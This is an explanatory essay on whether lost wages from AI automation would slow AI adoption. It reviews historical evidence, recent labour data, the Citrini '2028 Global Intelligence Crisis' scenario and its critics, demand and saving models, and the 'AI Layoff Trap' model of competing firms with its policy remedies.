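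In the model, employment and labour's share both eventually return to their earlier levels after a temporary burst of automation. But if automation becomes permanently easier to invent relative to new tasks, the economy settles at a lower labour share, and if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, firms end up automating everything. AI could plausibly cause either, since it makes software easier to write and lowers the cost of the capital that replaces people.

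The wage part of the mechanism has another weakness. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), some workers do tasks that AI can do equally well. Like the hand weavers, they can keep those tasks only by accepting less each time AI gets cheaper, and their pay falls regardless of how many of them there are. Some move into building and checking AI. The pay of engineers and other workers essential to AI developers grows faster than the economy, while the pay of people such as doctors and managers, who neither build AI nor compete with it, grows at the same rate as the economy.

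This model has no capital, so all income goes to some kind of worker as long as AI companies compete. It therefore can't be used to predict the labour share of the whole economy. In the model, a company with a monopoly on AI would charge more and sell less, so fewer workers would lose their tasks than under competition, though the monopolist would keep the profits.

High wages can also undo the correction. Lydia Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, initially hoped that people could keep their share by mastering ever more complex tasks. A colleague pointed out that as long as human wages remain a large expense, companies can profit by automating the work that earns them. Any new task that pays well is therefore an obvious next target for automation.

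### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, installed mechanical switches in more than half its network, and callers began dialling numbers themselves. Because cities switched at different times, researchers can compare young women in cities that had just lost these jobs with young women in cities that still had them.

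James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that mechanisation eliminated most telephone operators' jobs in a city. Yet later cohorts of young women, who would have been likely to become operators, were no less likely to have work. Growth in clerical and lower-paid service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, made up for the loss.

The women who already had the job did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-tree records to follow them from one census to the next. Ten years later, former operators in cities that had mechanised were more likely to have stopped working, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

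This is good evidence for reinstatement, with some limits. Young women could move into office work because machines of the time couldn't do it, and cities adjusted one by one because AT&T took decades to convert its network. As far as the study shows, the new jobs were not a result of operators becoming cheap to hire. Offices were growing anyway. The comparison also measures only jobs, not whether women as a group received as large a share of what they produced.

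### Young workers since 2022

So far AI seems to have affected people in the opposite order. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, with little sign of them where AI mostly assists workers.

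The number of jobs adjusted much more than pay did. This weakens the self-correcting mechanism, which depends on displaced workers' wages falling. If employers stop hiring juniors instead of lowering their pay, automating their work stays as attractive as before.

AI may not have caused the decline. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies had hired far more people during the pandemic than they wanted to keep. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Danish administrative records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. But their data stop in 2024, and both studies mostly concern AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

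More recent national figures are consistent with employers keeping their staff but hiring little. Fortune (2026) describes weak hiring alongside very high corporate margins. In December 2026 International Business Times reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades. New claims mostly track layoffs, so they can be low even when graduates struggle to find a first job. Over the year to the third quarter, output in the business sector outside farming rose 2.3 percent, while hours worked rose only 0.2 percent.

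A hiring freeze causes less visible harm than a mass layoff, and probably less protest. But fewer people then learn the job, so firms may later have little choice but to use AI.

### Investment that employs few people

British wages recovered partly because owners reinvested their profits in things that needed workers. Paul Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, argues that AI investment is now doing roughly the reverse. A large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion to build and then employs between 50 and 150 people. The rest of the economy has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets for each worker, so the same sum would support more than 10,000 jobs there on average.

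This matters if the money would otherwise have gone into something else, and Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that it would have. The economy is near full employment, so AI companies compete with other borrowers for a limited supply of savings, which raises interest rates. Higher rates deter a developer who plans to pay off an apartment block over 30 years much more than a company buying chips that will be obsolete in a few years. Investment in housing, offices and factories therefore falls while AI spending continues. Data centres also use up electricity and memory chips that other industries need.

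In the technology boom of the 1990s, by contrast, other investment rose too. Krugman attributes this mostly to money flowing into the United States from abroad, which he doesn't see in the data now. The current boom also relies heavily on imported equipment. Fortune reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year up to 2023. Much of the work of making these computers therefore happens in other countries.

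Companies may spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects those people to find other jobs rather than become unemployed, but employers would compete less for workers, so wages would grow more slowly. His *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), published a week later, adds that real wages could conceivably fall. As recently as June, Krugman had been sceptical of the more extreme predictions about AI and labour.

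The ten million figure is a rough estimate and could well be too high. It uses an average across the economy, but Krugman says housing construction is one of the main things AI investment displaces, and a finished house provides almost no jobs. AI might also make workers in other industries more productive, which would raise demand for some of them. And if a recession left savings idle, AI investment would no longer have to displace anything else.

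The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, and the effect removes one possible brake on an AI boom. An investment boom normally raises interest rates until the boom itself slows. But if AI spending is less sensitive to rates than other spending, the higher rates mainly slow investment that would have raised demand for workers.

### Employment recovered but the labour share did not

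Since 2000, American employment has recovered from every recession, but labour's share of business income has not returned to its earlier level. Employment can recover without labour's share recovering because displaced people usually have to work, so they take jobs that pay less or depend less on scarce skills.

Before then, something did keep the share roughly stable. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement by automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5 percent a year, and new tasks raised it by almost exactly as much. Over the next thirty years, displacement sped up to 0.7 percent a year and the effect of new tasks slowed to 0.35 percent. They infer these numbers from unexplained changes in each industry's labour share, counting falls as displacement and rises as the effect of new tasks, so some of what looks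 like automation could be something else, such as weaker unions. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the effect of new tasks did not speed up along with displacement, even in thirty years, as it should have in a self-correcting market, though a correction may still be coming.

The record is therefore much better evidence for a force that restores employment than for one that restores labour's share. Reinstatement may have restored both in the four decades after the war, but that looks more like a fortunate balance than a law. In a February 2026 paper discussed by Conversable Economist (2026), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue for deliberately building AI that makes human expertise more valuable. There would be little need for this if cheaper labour reliably steered research in that direction.

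Even the recovery of employment depends on how long people keep a new task before machines learn it. Suppose new tasks equal to 1 percent of all work appear every year. People will eventually do about 40 percent of all work if each task needs them for 40 years, but only about 4 percent if AI learns each one in four years. Displaced clerks may also need a year or two to retrain, which would use up much of the time before AI learns the new task too.

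How quickly AI learns new tasks depends partly on what the tasks consist of. Nottingham quotes an argument that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, for example, but people already knew how to decide what they wanted, write, and read and judge the result. An AI system that had mastered those abilities could do the new job from the day it appeared. Nottingham contrasts two cases modelled by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the first, useful tasks can become complex without limit, and some work always remains for people. In the second, there is a limit to their complexity, which AI eventually passes, and no later invention brings the work back.

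Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves certain jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even though machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing, though the economy would produce somewhat less. Customers might insist on a human priest even if no law required one, but most employers would have to be forced to turn down a cheaper machine, so this kind of reinstatement would depend largely on people still having political power.

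## The 2028 crisis scenario: would lost wages cause a slump that slows AI?

The first feedback that might slow AI is weaker consumer demand, which could give firms less reason to invest in it. A version of this idea rattled the stock market in early 2026, but in that version the slump made firms adopt AI faster.

### The scenario

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* on 22 February 2026 under the headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The firm developed it with the investor Alap Shah and wrote it as a memo from 30 June 2028, which it calls a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

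The trouble starts with business software. AI can write programs cheaply, so customers demand discounts by threatening to build their own. The software company ServiceNow also charges per user, so when its clients cut 15 percent of their staff, they cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own workforce and spends the savings on AI. Other companies with many office workers do the same, using the savings from each round of layoffs to buy the AI that makes the next round possible.

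The people who lose these jobs take worse ones, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. One product manager goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. High earners like her matter a lot for demand because, by Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners do more than half of consumer spending. Those who lose their jobs draw on savings for two or three quarters, so their spending falls late. Then software companies default on their loans, the life insurers that hold those loans get into difficulty, and lenders start to doubt the $13 trillion of American home mortgages.

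In Citrini Research's scenario, falling demand does not slow AI. A company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million while its AI budget quadruples, so data centres keep growing through the recession. Interest rate cuts don't help much, because cheap credit doesn't make a product manager competitive with an AI agent that costs $200 a month. Labour's share of income falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028, and federal tax receipts run 12 percent below forecast just as more people need support.

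The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones 1.7 percent. DoorDash and American Express, which both do badly in the scenario, lost more than 6.5 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. But President Trump had also just raised tariffs, which the Associated Press mentioned first in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026). In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that traders had learned anything, since DoorDash's software was easy to copy long before AI.

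So far the labour market has done better than in the scenario, where real wages fall for most of 2026. In reality they have risen slightly, and few people are filing new claims for unemployment benefits. This doesn't yet test the main claim, because the scenario's big wave of layoffs comes in the second half of 2027.

### What the critics showed

Economists objected most to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates in the real economy. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that there is no such thing, because every dollar of output is somebody's income. If labour's share falls by ten points, he argues, owners get those ten points and then consume, lend or invest them. In Citrini's own story, owners put hundreds of billions into data centres, which creates demand for builders, chips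 and electricity. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, adds in its own reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

This is a good argument against Ghost GDP, but it gives little reason to rule out a recession. Output still equals income in a recession, since both fall together. The accounting doesn't show whether owners will spend and invest enough to replace what workers no longer buy.

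Paul Krugman thinks the people who gain from AI will spend enough to offset the cuts by those who lose income. AI that raises productivity also lowers prices, so people who keep their jobs can afford more. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he couldn't think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry caused a general crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended. The one exception he allows is that the losers might be so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. He sees no evidence for that, though Citrini tries to describe such a case in its passages on mortgages and software loans. Smith also considers a financial crisis one of two vaguely plausible routes to a crash, but thinks neither is likely.

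Some commentators offered Engels' pause as a partial defence of the scenario. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Robert Allen himself told the Financial Times he would date a new pause in Britain and America from the early 1970s. But British output kept growing through the original pause because owners invested their profits. The episode supports Citrini's fear that workers could fall behind for decades, and suggests that this can happen without a collapse in demand.

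Albrecht also disputes Citrini's claim that the spiral has no natural brake. He says that prices are the brake and that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at caring for patients. Using AI for care means giving up ten hours' worth of human coding for each hour's worth of human care, while a person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This works as long as AI capacity is scarce enough that using it for care means less coding. Even then, it guarantees only that people have some work, at whatever wage makes them cheaper than AI. Handloom weavers kept their work on similar terms, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall.

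The brake that Citadel Securities proposes is more useful for slowing AI. Replacing office workers would take far more compute than companies use now. If demand made compute more expensive than labour for some tasks, firms would stop replacing people in them. Like any chip shortage, this brake doesn't depend on people having wages.

According to Citadel, a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, very little extra investment and no limits on compute. This is a good argument against a crash by 2028, but it is less reassuring over a longer period, because people who worry about gradual disempowerment expect near-total replacement of labour.

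### How much could spending fall?

Smith complained that without an explicit model nobody could see why Citrini's economy crashes. The economist Alex Imas had published such a model about a month before the scenario appeared, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* It begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, who each want at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and everyone may be better off. When machines take over the coconut picking too, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

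The model behind the story has one main equation:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is spending that doesn't depend on current income. The average propensity to consume is the average of workers' and owners' marginal propensities, weighted by their shares of income. The division accounts for each dollar spent becoming income for someone else, who spends part of it in turn. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents.

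| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62 | 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 = about 52 |

Output nearly halves, although the economy could produce far more than before. AI cuts prices by 30 percent, but this raises baseline consumption only a little because Imas assumes that people soon have enough of most things (satiation). To keep output at 100, baseline consumption would have to roughly double from its original level, to about 76.5 (100 × 0.765).

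The same equation gives the point at which output starts to fall for other levels of baseline consumption:

| Baseline consumption after AI | Output falls if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | never |

The result therefore depends heavily on satiation. If people buy little more when goods get cheaper, output falls after labour's share drops by only a few points. If they double their baseline spending, workers could lose nearly all of that share without a slump. Imas's example of satiation is lighting, whose price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people buying 40,000 times as much. But a commenter under the essay put the increase per person at about 13,000 times, and if that is roughly right, demand for light took a very long time to satiate.

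The simple model also leaves out investment, so whatever owners save vanishes. In Imas's second version, investment starts at 15 percent of output. To keep output at 100 after the same collapse in wages, investment would have to rise above 50 percent of output. If it stays at 15 percent, output falls to about 37. Normally interest rates would fall until somebody wanted to borrow the extra savings, so output would fall this far only if rates hit a floor first.

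Imas himself thinks a collapse is unlikely. Labour's share of income would probably have to fall very far to cause one. He expects a gradual transition in which people keep work that needs physical presence or trust. Rich people keep finding new things to want, such as life extension or AI companions, and firms would invest to supply them. Governments would also step in before output shrank. But he thinks weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

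### How a central bank could turn the slump into a boom

Many models of automation rule out a slump by assumption. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, assumes a fixed workforce and full employment, so automation moves tasks to machines without creating unemployment. In Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), wages adjust slowly, so people can be out of work when demand is weak. Workers in this model spend everything they earn, while capitalists save a larger fraction of their income as they get richer.

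Since workers spend all their income, only owners' income can go unspent. Output therefore settles at the level where owners earn exactly as much as they spend on consumption and investment. Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. Owners' total spending then doesn't change, but AI raises their share of income from 40 percent to 43. Owners earned 40 out of 100 before, and they still earn 40. For that to be 43 percent of output, output has to fall to about 93, so workers' income falls from 60 to 53.

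In this model, investment stays at its original level during the slump. Firms want more machines because machines can do more of the work, but they also expect weaker sales, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same advance in AI eventually raises output by about 10 percent in the numerical example. Firms expect good sales, so they build the machines they need, and investment leads the boom. Workers consume less at first because their share of income drops before production has grown much, but they later consume more than they did before AI. Fornaro and Wolf argue that policy may determine whether AI causes a slump or a boom, and they stress that they aren't predicting a slump.

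Central banks would face two problems, the first of which is inflation. Automation reduces demand for labour, so early in the transition full employment may require lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through rising prices instead. A central bank that refused to allow any extra inflation would temporarily raise unemployment. The transition would therefore bring an unusual combination of fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak job market.

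The second problem comes after the investment boom. While firms are building machines, the interest rate that would keep everyone employed is high, which fits Krugman's account of AI companies pushing up rates today. When the boom ends, workers' weak spending lowers that rate. If it falls below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate far below zero to match, because savers can hold cash instead. Output then stays below its potential and investment slumps too, a situation called a liquidity trap.

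*Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, disputes that AGI would cause a lasting shortage of demand. It points to wealth effects (when prices fall, people's savings buy more) and argues that somebody would invest the money a central bank creates unless prospects were miserable. This is persuasive for the building phase, when there is plenty to invest in, but less clearly so once the machines are in place, which is when the trap appears in Fornaro and Wolf's example.

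Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies, or equivalently cuts in taxes on labour. The government pays part of firms' wage bills, funded in the model by a tax on capitalists. This lowers the cost of employing people, which holds down prices, and it gives money to workers, who spend it. A subsidy during a boom leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which displaces some investment, while a subsidy in a liquidity trap encourages investment.

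The model assumes that firms always automate as far as the technology allows, in the slump as well as the boom, so it can't test whether a slump slows the handover of tasks to machines. The assumption looks reasonable for a firm, given the paper's own numbers. At the start of the example, a machine does a task for about 77 percent of what a worker costs, so wages would have to fall by nearly a quarter relative to the cost of machines before firms had a reason to stop automating.

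### When workers save too little to pay for the machines

Lost wages can also slow automation by reducing saving, even if everything produced is sold. *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, models this. People in the model work when young, save part of their wages and live on the savings when old. Those savings pay for the country's machines and buildings. Some workers write software, and the trouble starts when software begins to last longer.

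At first programmers do well because the code they write keeps its value. But old code accumulates and competes with their new work. For example, once a chess program can beat every human player, nobody needs to pay for another chess program. Programmers then move into jobs that machines can't do and push down wages there, so young people save less and the next generation has less capital to work with. In one simulation that Imas reports, national income first rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages fall by 25 percent.

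*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda) shows that making robots more productive can, after a generation, reduce both what robots produce and total output. Of these models, this one comes closest to automation that slows itself. But *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that the damage is more likely when people save little, and that a large improvement in robots can sometimes help in the long run where a small one hurts. When Benzell's simulation uses a much higher saving rate, everyone ends up permanently better off.

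The mechanism is also very slow, since one period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years. And it depends on workers' savings being important, which may stop being true. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study what they call breakaway, the point at which income from machines and AI pays for further automation without any help from workers.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an economy produces 100 and needs to invest 20 to keep automating. Owners save 40 percent of their income and workers save 10 percent. If workers earn 60, they save 6 and owners save 16, so owners can't fund the investment alone. Once owners earn 50, they save 20 and no longer need workers' savings. In this example, workers lose their leverage as savers while they still earn half of all income.

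Edhan and Hellman also find that further automation can make breakaway easier to sustain even if it lowers output, as long as enough income shifts to the owners of machines and AI. An investor who expects wages to shrink may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. British owners paid for mechanisation out of profits and rents, and seem never to have needed workers' savings. In the United States today, the richest tenth own most of the capital, so the saving feedback is probably already weak.

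### When a slump would slow AI

The effect of weak demand on AI spending depends on why firms buy AI. Citrini's hypothetical company now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Before the layoffs began, it spent $5 million on AI. If a slump cuts its sales by a quarter and it needs a quarter less of everything, its payroll falls to $52.5 million and its AI spending to $15 million, still three times the original amount. Sales would have to fall by 75 percent to bring AI spending back to $5 million. When firms buy AI to replace staff, a slump mostly cuts jobs. A single firm also has little reason to limit layoffs to protect demand, because most of the sales its layoffs destroy are other firms' sales, as *The AI Layoff Trap* argues.

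Companies that build data centres or train new models, by contrast, borrow now against revenue they expect over several years. A poor revenue forecast can therefore stop a project, and a banking crisis can stop it even when the forecast is good. One of the less convincing parts of Citrini's scenario is that the largest technology companies keep spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres while credit markets seize up. A real financial crisis could plausibly delay new AI capacity until lenders recovered, though firms would keep using the chips and software they already had.

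Governments would try to end such a slump. If they succeeded, sales and credit would recover, and so would investment in AI. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, full employment brings more investment in automation than the slump does. A successful stimulus would therefore protect jobs but also end any slowdown in AI that the slump had caused. If the stimulus failed, people would stay out of work while firms kept replacing workers. A slump would also be a bad way to preserve human influence, because the unemployed would lose income and bargaining power immediately.

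The feedback also weakens as wages shrink. In Imas's example, moving a dollar from a worker to an owner cuts spending by 70 cents. If workers get 60 percent of all income, losing all of it would directly cut spending by 42 percent of total income. Once their share falls to 5 percent, the cut would be only 3.5 percent. Owners and companies would be doing most of the buying by then, so further layoffs would hardly affect sales.

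### Transfers that keep people spending

By Imas's numbers, with labour's share at 5 percent and baseline consumption at 40, the government would have to move about 52 percent of national income from owners to workers to keep output at 100. Workers would then receive 57 percent of all income, nearly as much as before AI, and consumer spending would not fall. But more than nine-tenths of workers' income would depend on the government continuing to pay it.

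The payments would solve the demand problem but would not restore people's leverage, because those who live on transfers have no work to withhold. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), production stays stable under every policy, but if a government runs persistent deficits, its debt grows explosively because interest on the debt grows faster than the economy. Lasting transfers would therefore need funding from either taxes on the owners or publicly owned assets. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that Shah has called for a tax on windfall gains from AI, and the scenario includes a proposal for a public claim on AI profits that would pay dividends to households.

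Imas prefers a national wealth fund in which every citizen has a stake that they can't sell. Otherwise some people would lose theirs through bad decisions, emergencies or fraud, and have no income from either work or capital. A government would probably find a personal stake harder to take away than a benefit, because it would have to override ownership rights and not just change a budget. But citizens who can't sell their stakes can't punish a badly run company by selling. If the government controls the fund and votes its shares, citizens can influence those companies only through elections.

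Employment subsidies preserve a little more leverage, because people stay in workplaces and keep their skills. But a strike would do little harm to an employer who kept workers only because of the subsidy. Fornaro and Wolf assume a subsidy too small to change which tasks firms automate. A larger one might keep people doing some of those tasks, but workers would then need enough political power to keep the government paying for it.

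## The AI Layoff Trap: why competing firms keep automating as customers lose income

When a company lays off staff, it loses some sales, but other companies bear most of the total loss. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). Firms in the model know exactly how much demand their layoffs destroy, yet they automate nearly as much as they would if layoffs didn't reduce sales.

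### Seven firms with the same customers

The model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks and chooses what fraction of them to give to AI. Three other numbers matter:

- s is the cost saving per automated task, meaning the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the demand lost per automated task, meaning the part of the displaced worker's lost income that would have gone on the industry's products.
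- k is the integration cost, which measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on from its easiest tasks.

If a firm automates a fraction a of its tasks and the industry average is ā, its profit per task changes by

s·a − ℓ·ā − ½k·a²

The firms share the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task gets the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest, and this is the demand externality. Automating slightly more also adds k·a in integration costs, so the firm stops when k·a equals s − ℓ/N. If the firms instead chose one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ:

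competitive rate = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

joint-profit rate = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

In the paper's illustrative case the wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.30, so s is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. With seven firms, each bears only 0.05 of that. If k is 1, the formulas give the following results, with money counted in wages per 100 tasks:

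| How firms choose | Tasks automated | Change in profit | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise joint profit | 35% | +6.1 | −24.5 |
| Compete | 65% | +1.6 | −45.5 |
| Ignore lost demand | 70% | 0 | −49.0 |

Firms that acted together would automate half as much as firms that ignored the effect of layoffs on demand, a reduction of 35 percentage points. Competition shrinks that reduction to five points. It also costs owners about three-quarters of the profit they could have made from AI, so the extra automation hurts both owners and workers.

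### When every firm would rather keep its staff

The problem is starkest when AI is only a little cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 0.80 per task, so that s is 0.20, and integration costs nothing. Each of the seven firms has 100 tasks. One firm's change in profit then depends on its own choice and its rivals':

| | Six rivals keep their staff | Six rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its staff | 0 | −30 |
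| Firm automates | +15 | −15 |

The firm is 15 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. But if all seven automate, each ends up 15 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each player makes their own best move. Talking to each other doesn't help, because a firm that believed its rivals' promises to hold back would still gain by automating.

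This version requires the saving from automation to be smaller than the demand lost, so here AI must cost more than 0.65. At a cost of 0.30 and with no integration cost, firms would automate everything even if they acted together. Cheap AI therefore removes the dilemma for owners, but workers are still harmed. Owners as a group have a reason to protect their customers' wages only while AI is fairly expensive or hard to integrate.

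### More competitors and better AI

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k, so it grows with the number of firms. In the example, a single firm would automate 35 percent of tasks, two firms 52.5 percent, seven firms 65 percent and a hundred firms almost 70 percent. Most of the increase comes from the first few competitors, so customers' lost income can fail to restrain automation even in an industry with few firms.

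Cheaper AI raises both rates equally. If its cost falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the competitive rate rises to 85 percent and the joint-profit rate to 55 percent, so the gap stays at 30 points. The gap widens if AI produces more than a person, because firms then also automate to take customers from each other. If one of seven equal firms raises its output by 10 percent, its share of sales rises from 14.3 to about 15.5 percent. Once the other six have done the same, each firm's share is 14.3 percent again. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place.

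### If displaced workers find other jobs

All of this assumes that people who lose their jobs end up with less income. If they find equally well-paid work, ℓ is zero and the gap disappears. If they find better-paid work, the gap reverses, because each automated task then raises spending, most of which goes to other firms, and competing firms automate too little to maximize their joint profit. If displaced workers earn 20 percent more than before, the joint-profit rate in the example is 80 percent and the competitive rate is about 71 percent.

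Past technologies often led to better jobs eventually, but Falk and Tsoukalas point to evidence that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses. More recently, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied American workers leaving shrinking occupations with high exposure to AI. These workers were 5.2 times more likely to move into another declining occupation than into a growing one, and nearly 70 percent moved down or sideways. This makes a general move into better work look unlikely, but the findings don't show how much income these workers lost, since a sideways move may not reduce a worker's pay.

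Retraining programmes aim to increase the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. In the example, raising that share from 30 to 60 percent lowers ℓ to 0.20 and shrinks the gap from 30 points to about 17. The gap shrinks because the joint-profit rate rises to 50 percent. The competitive rate also rises slightly, from 65 to 67 percent, because layoffs now reduce sales by less. Retraining therefore makes automation less harmful without slowing it, and it preserves people's leverage only if employers need them in the new jobs.

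### Basic income, profit taxes and shares for workers

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, doesn't change the automation rate in the model. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and also receives a basic income of $12,000. If she loses her job and finds no other, her income falls from $62,000 to $12,000. She loses $50,000, just as she would without the basic income, so her layoff costs the firms she buys from just as much. The payment raises sales whether or not firms automate, so it gives them no reason to change how much they automate. It might even make things slightly worse, because higher sales attract new firms and more firms widen the gap.

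Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that this result follows from how the model defines a basic income. He argues that a secure income would let people retrain, start businesses or wait for a good job, so displaced workers would recover more of what they lost. He also expects people with secure incomes to spend more on things made by other people, which the model can't represent because it treats human and AI output as identical. The paper cautions that its result doesn't cover every kind of basic income.

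Santens is right that the result is narrow. But if a basic income worked as he hopes, it would have the same effect as retraining and leave automation at least as fast as before. People who could afford to refuse low pay might also push wages up. If wages rose by 10 percent in the example, the competitive rate would go from 65 to about 75 percent. Santens wouldn't mind, because he wants automation to go as fast as is safe and everyone to share the proceeds. Among other proposals, he suggests that public companies issue about 1.5 percent in new shares each year to a national wealth fund. After 30 years the fund would own roughly 36 percent of each company, which would give citizens some leverage if they controlled how it voted.

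A tax on profits fails because it takes the same share whether or not the firm automates. If a firm makes $10 million with its staff and $12 million with AI, a 30 percent tax leaves it with $7 million or $8.4 million, so AI is still more profitable. Real profit taxes can affect investment through rules on which costs a firm may deduct, but the model leaves those rules out.

Giving workers part of the profits slows automation, because some of the money a firm saves returns to the industry as spending, and the industry loses customers when profits fall. But the effect is small. Even if workers received all the profits in the example, firms would still automate 61 percent of their tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because each dollar it gave its workers would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

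Severance pay reduces automation more. If a firm has to pay 0.20 of a wage for each task it automates, the competitive automation rate falls from 65 to about 46 percent. That is a large reduction for a fairly modest payment, but Falk and Tsoukalas don't count it as a full solution because some of the externality remains. Workers would need a strong union or a law to get severance, and both are easier to obtain before automation than after.

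### A tax on each automated task

The remedy that works fully in the model is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges firms for the harm they impose on others. Here the correct tax per automated task is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30. It doubles the cost of using AI from 0.30 to 0.60, and competing firms then automate 35 percent of their tasks. Even half this tax would eliminate about three-quarters of the lost profit, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the correct one.

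Firms would probably still oppose the tax. In the example, it raises 10.5 wages per 100 tasks, while the gain from automating 35 percent of tasks is 6.1. Unless the government returned the money to them, firms would end up worse off than under unrestrained competition. But if firms got the money back, displaced workers would get none of it. Giving it all to the workers would replace slightly more than 40 percent of the income they had lost.

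The tax also corrects only the harm that firms do to each other's sales. If integration became easier and k fell from 1 to 0.35, the joint-profit rate would be 100 percent, and firms would automate everything even with the tax at its correct level. Keeping automation at 35 percent would then take a tax of about 0.53. This extra tax would lower total profits, so a government that wanted to preserve people's leverage would need to justify it on other grounds.

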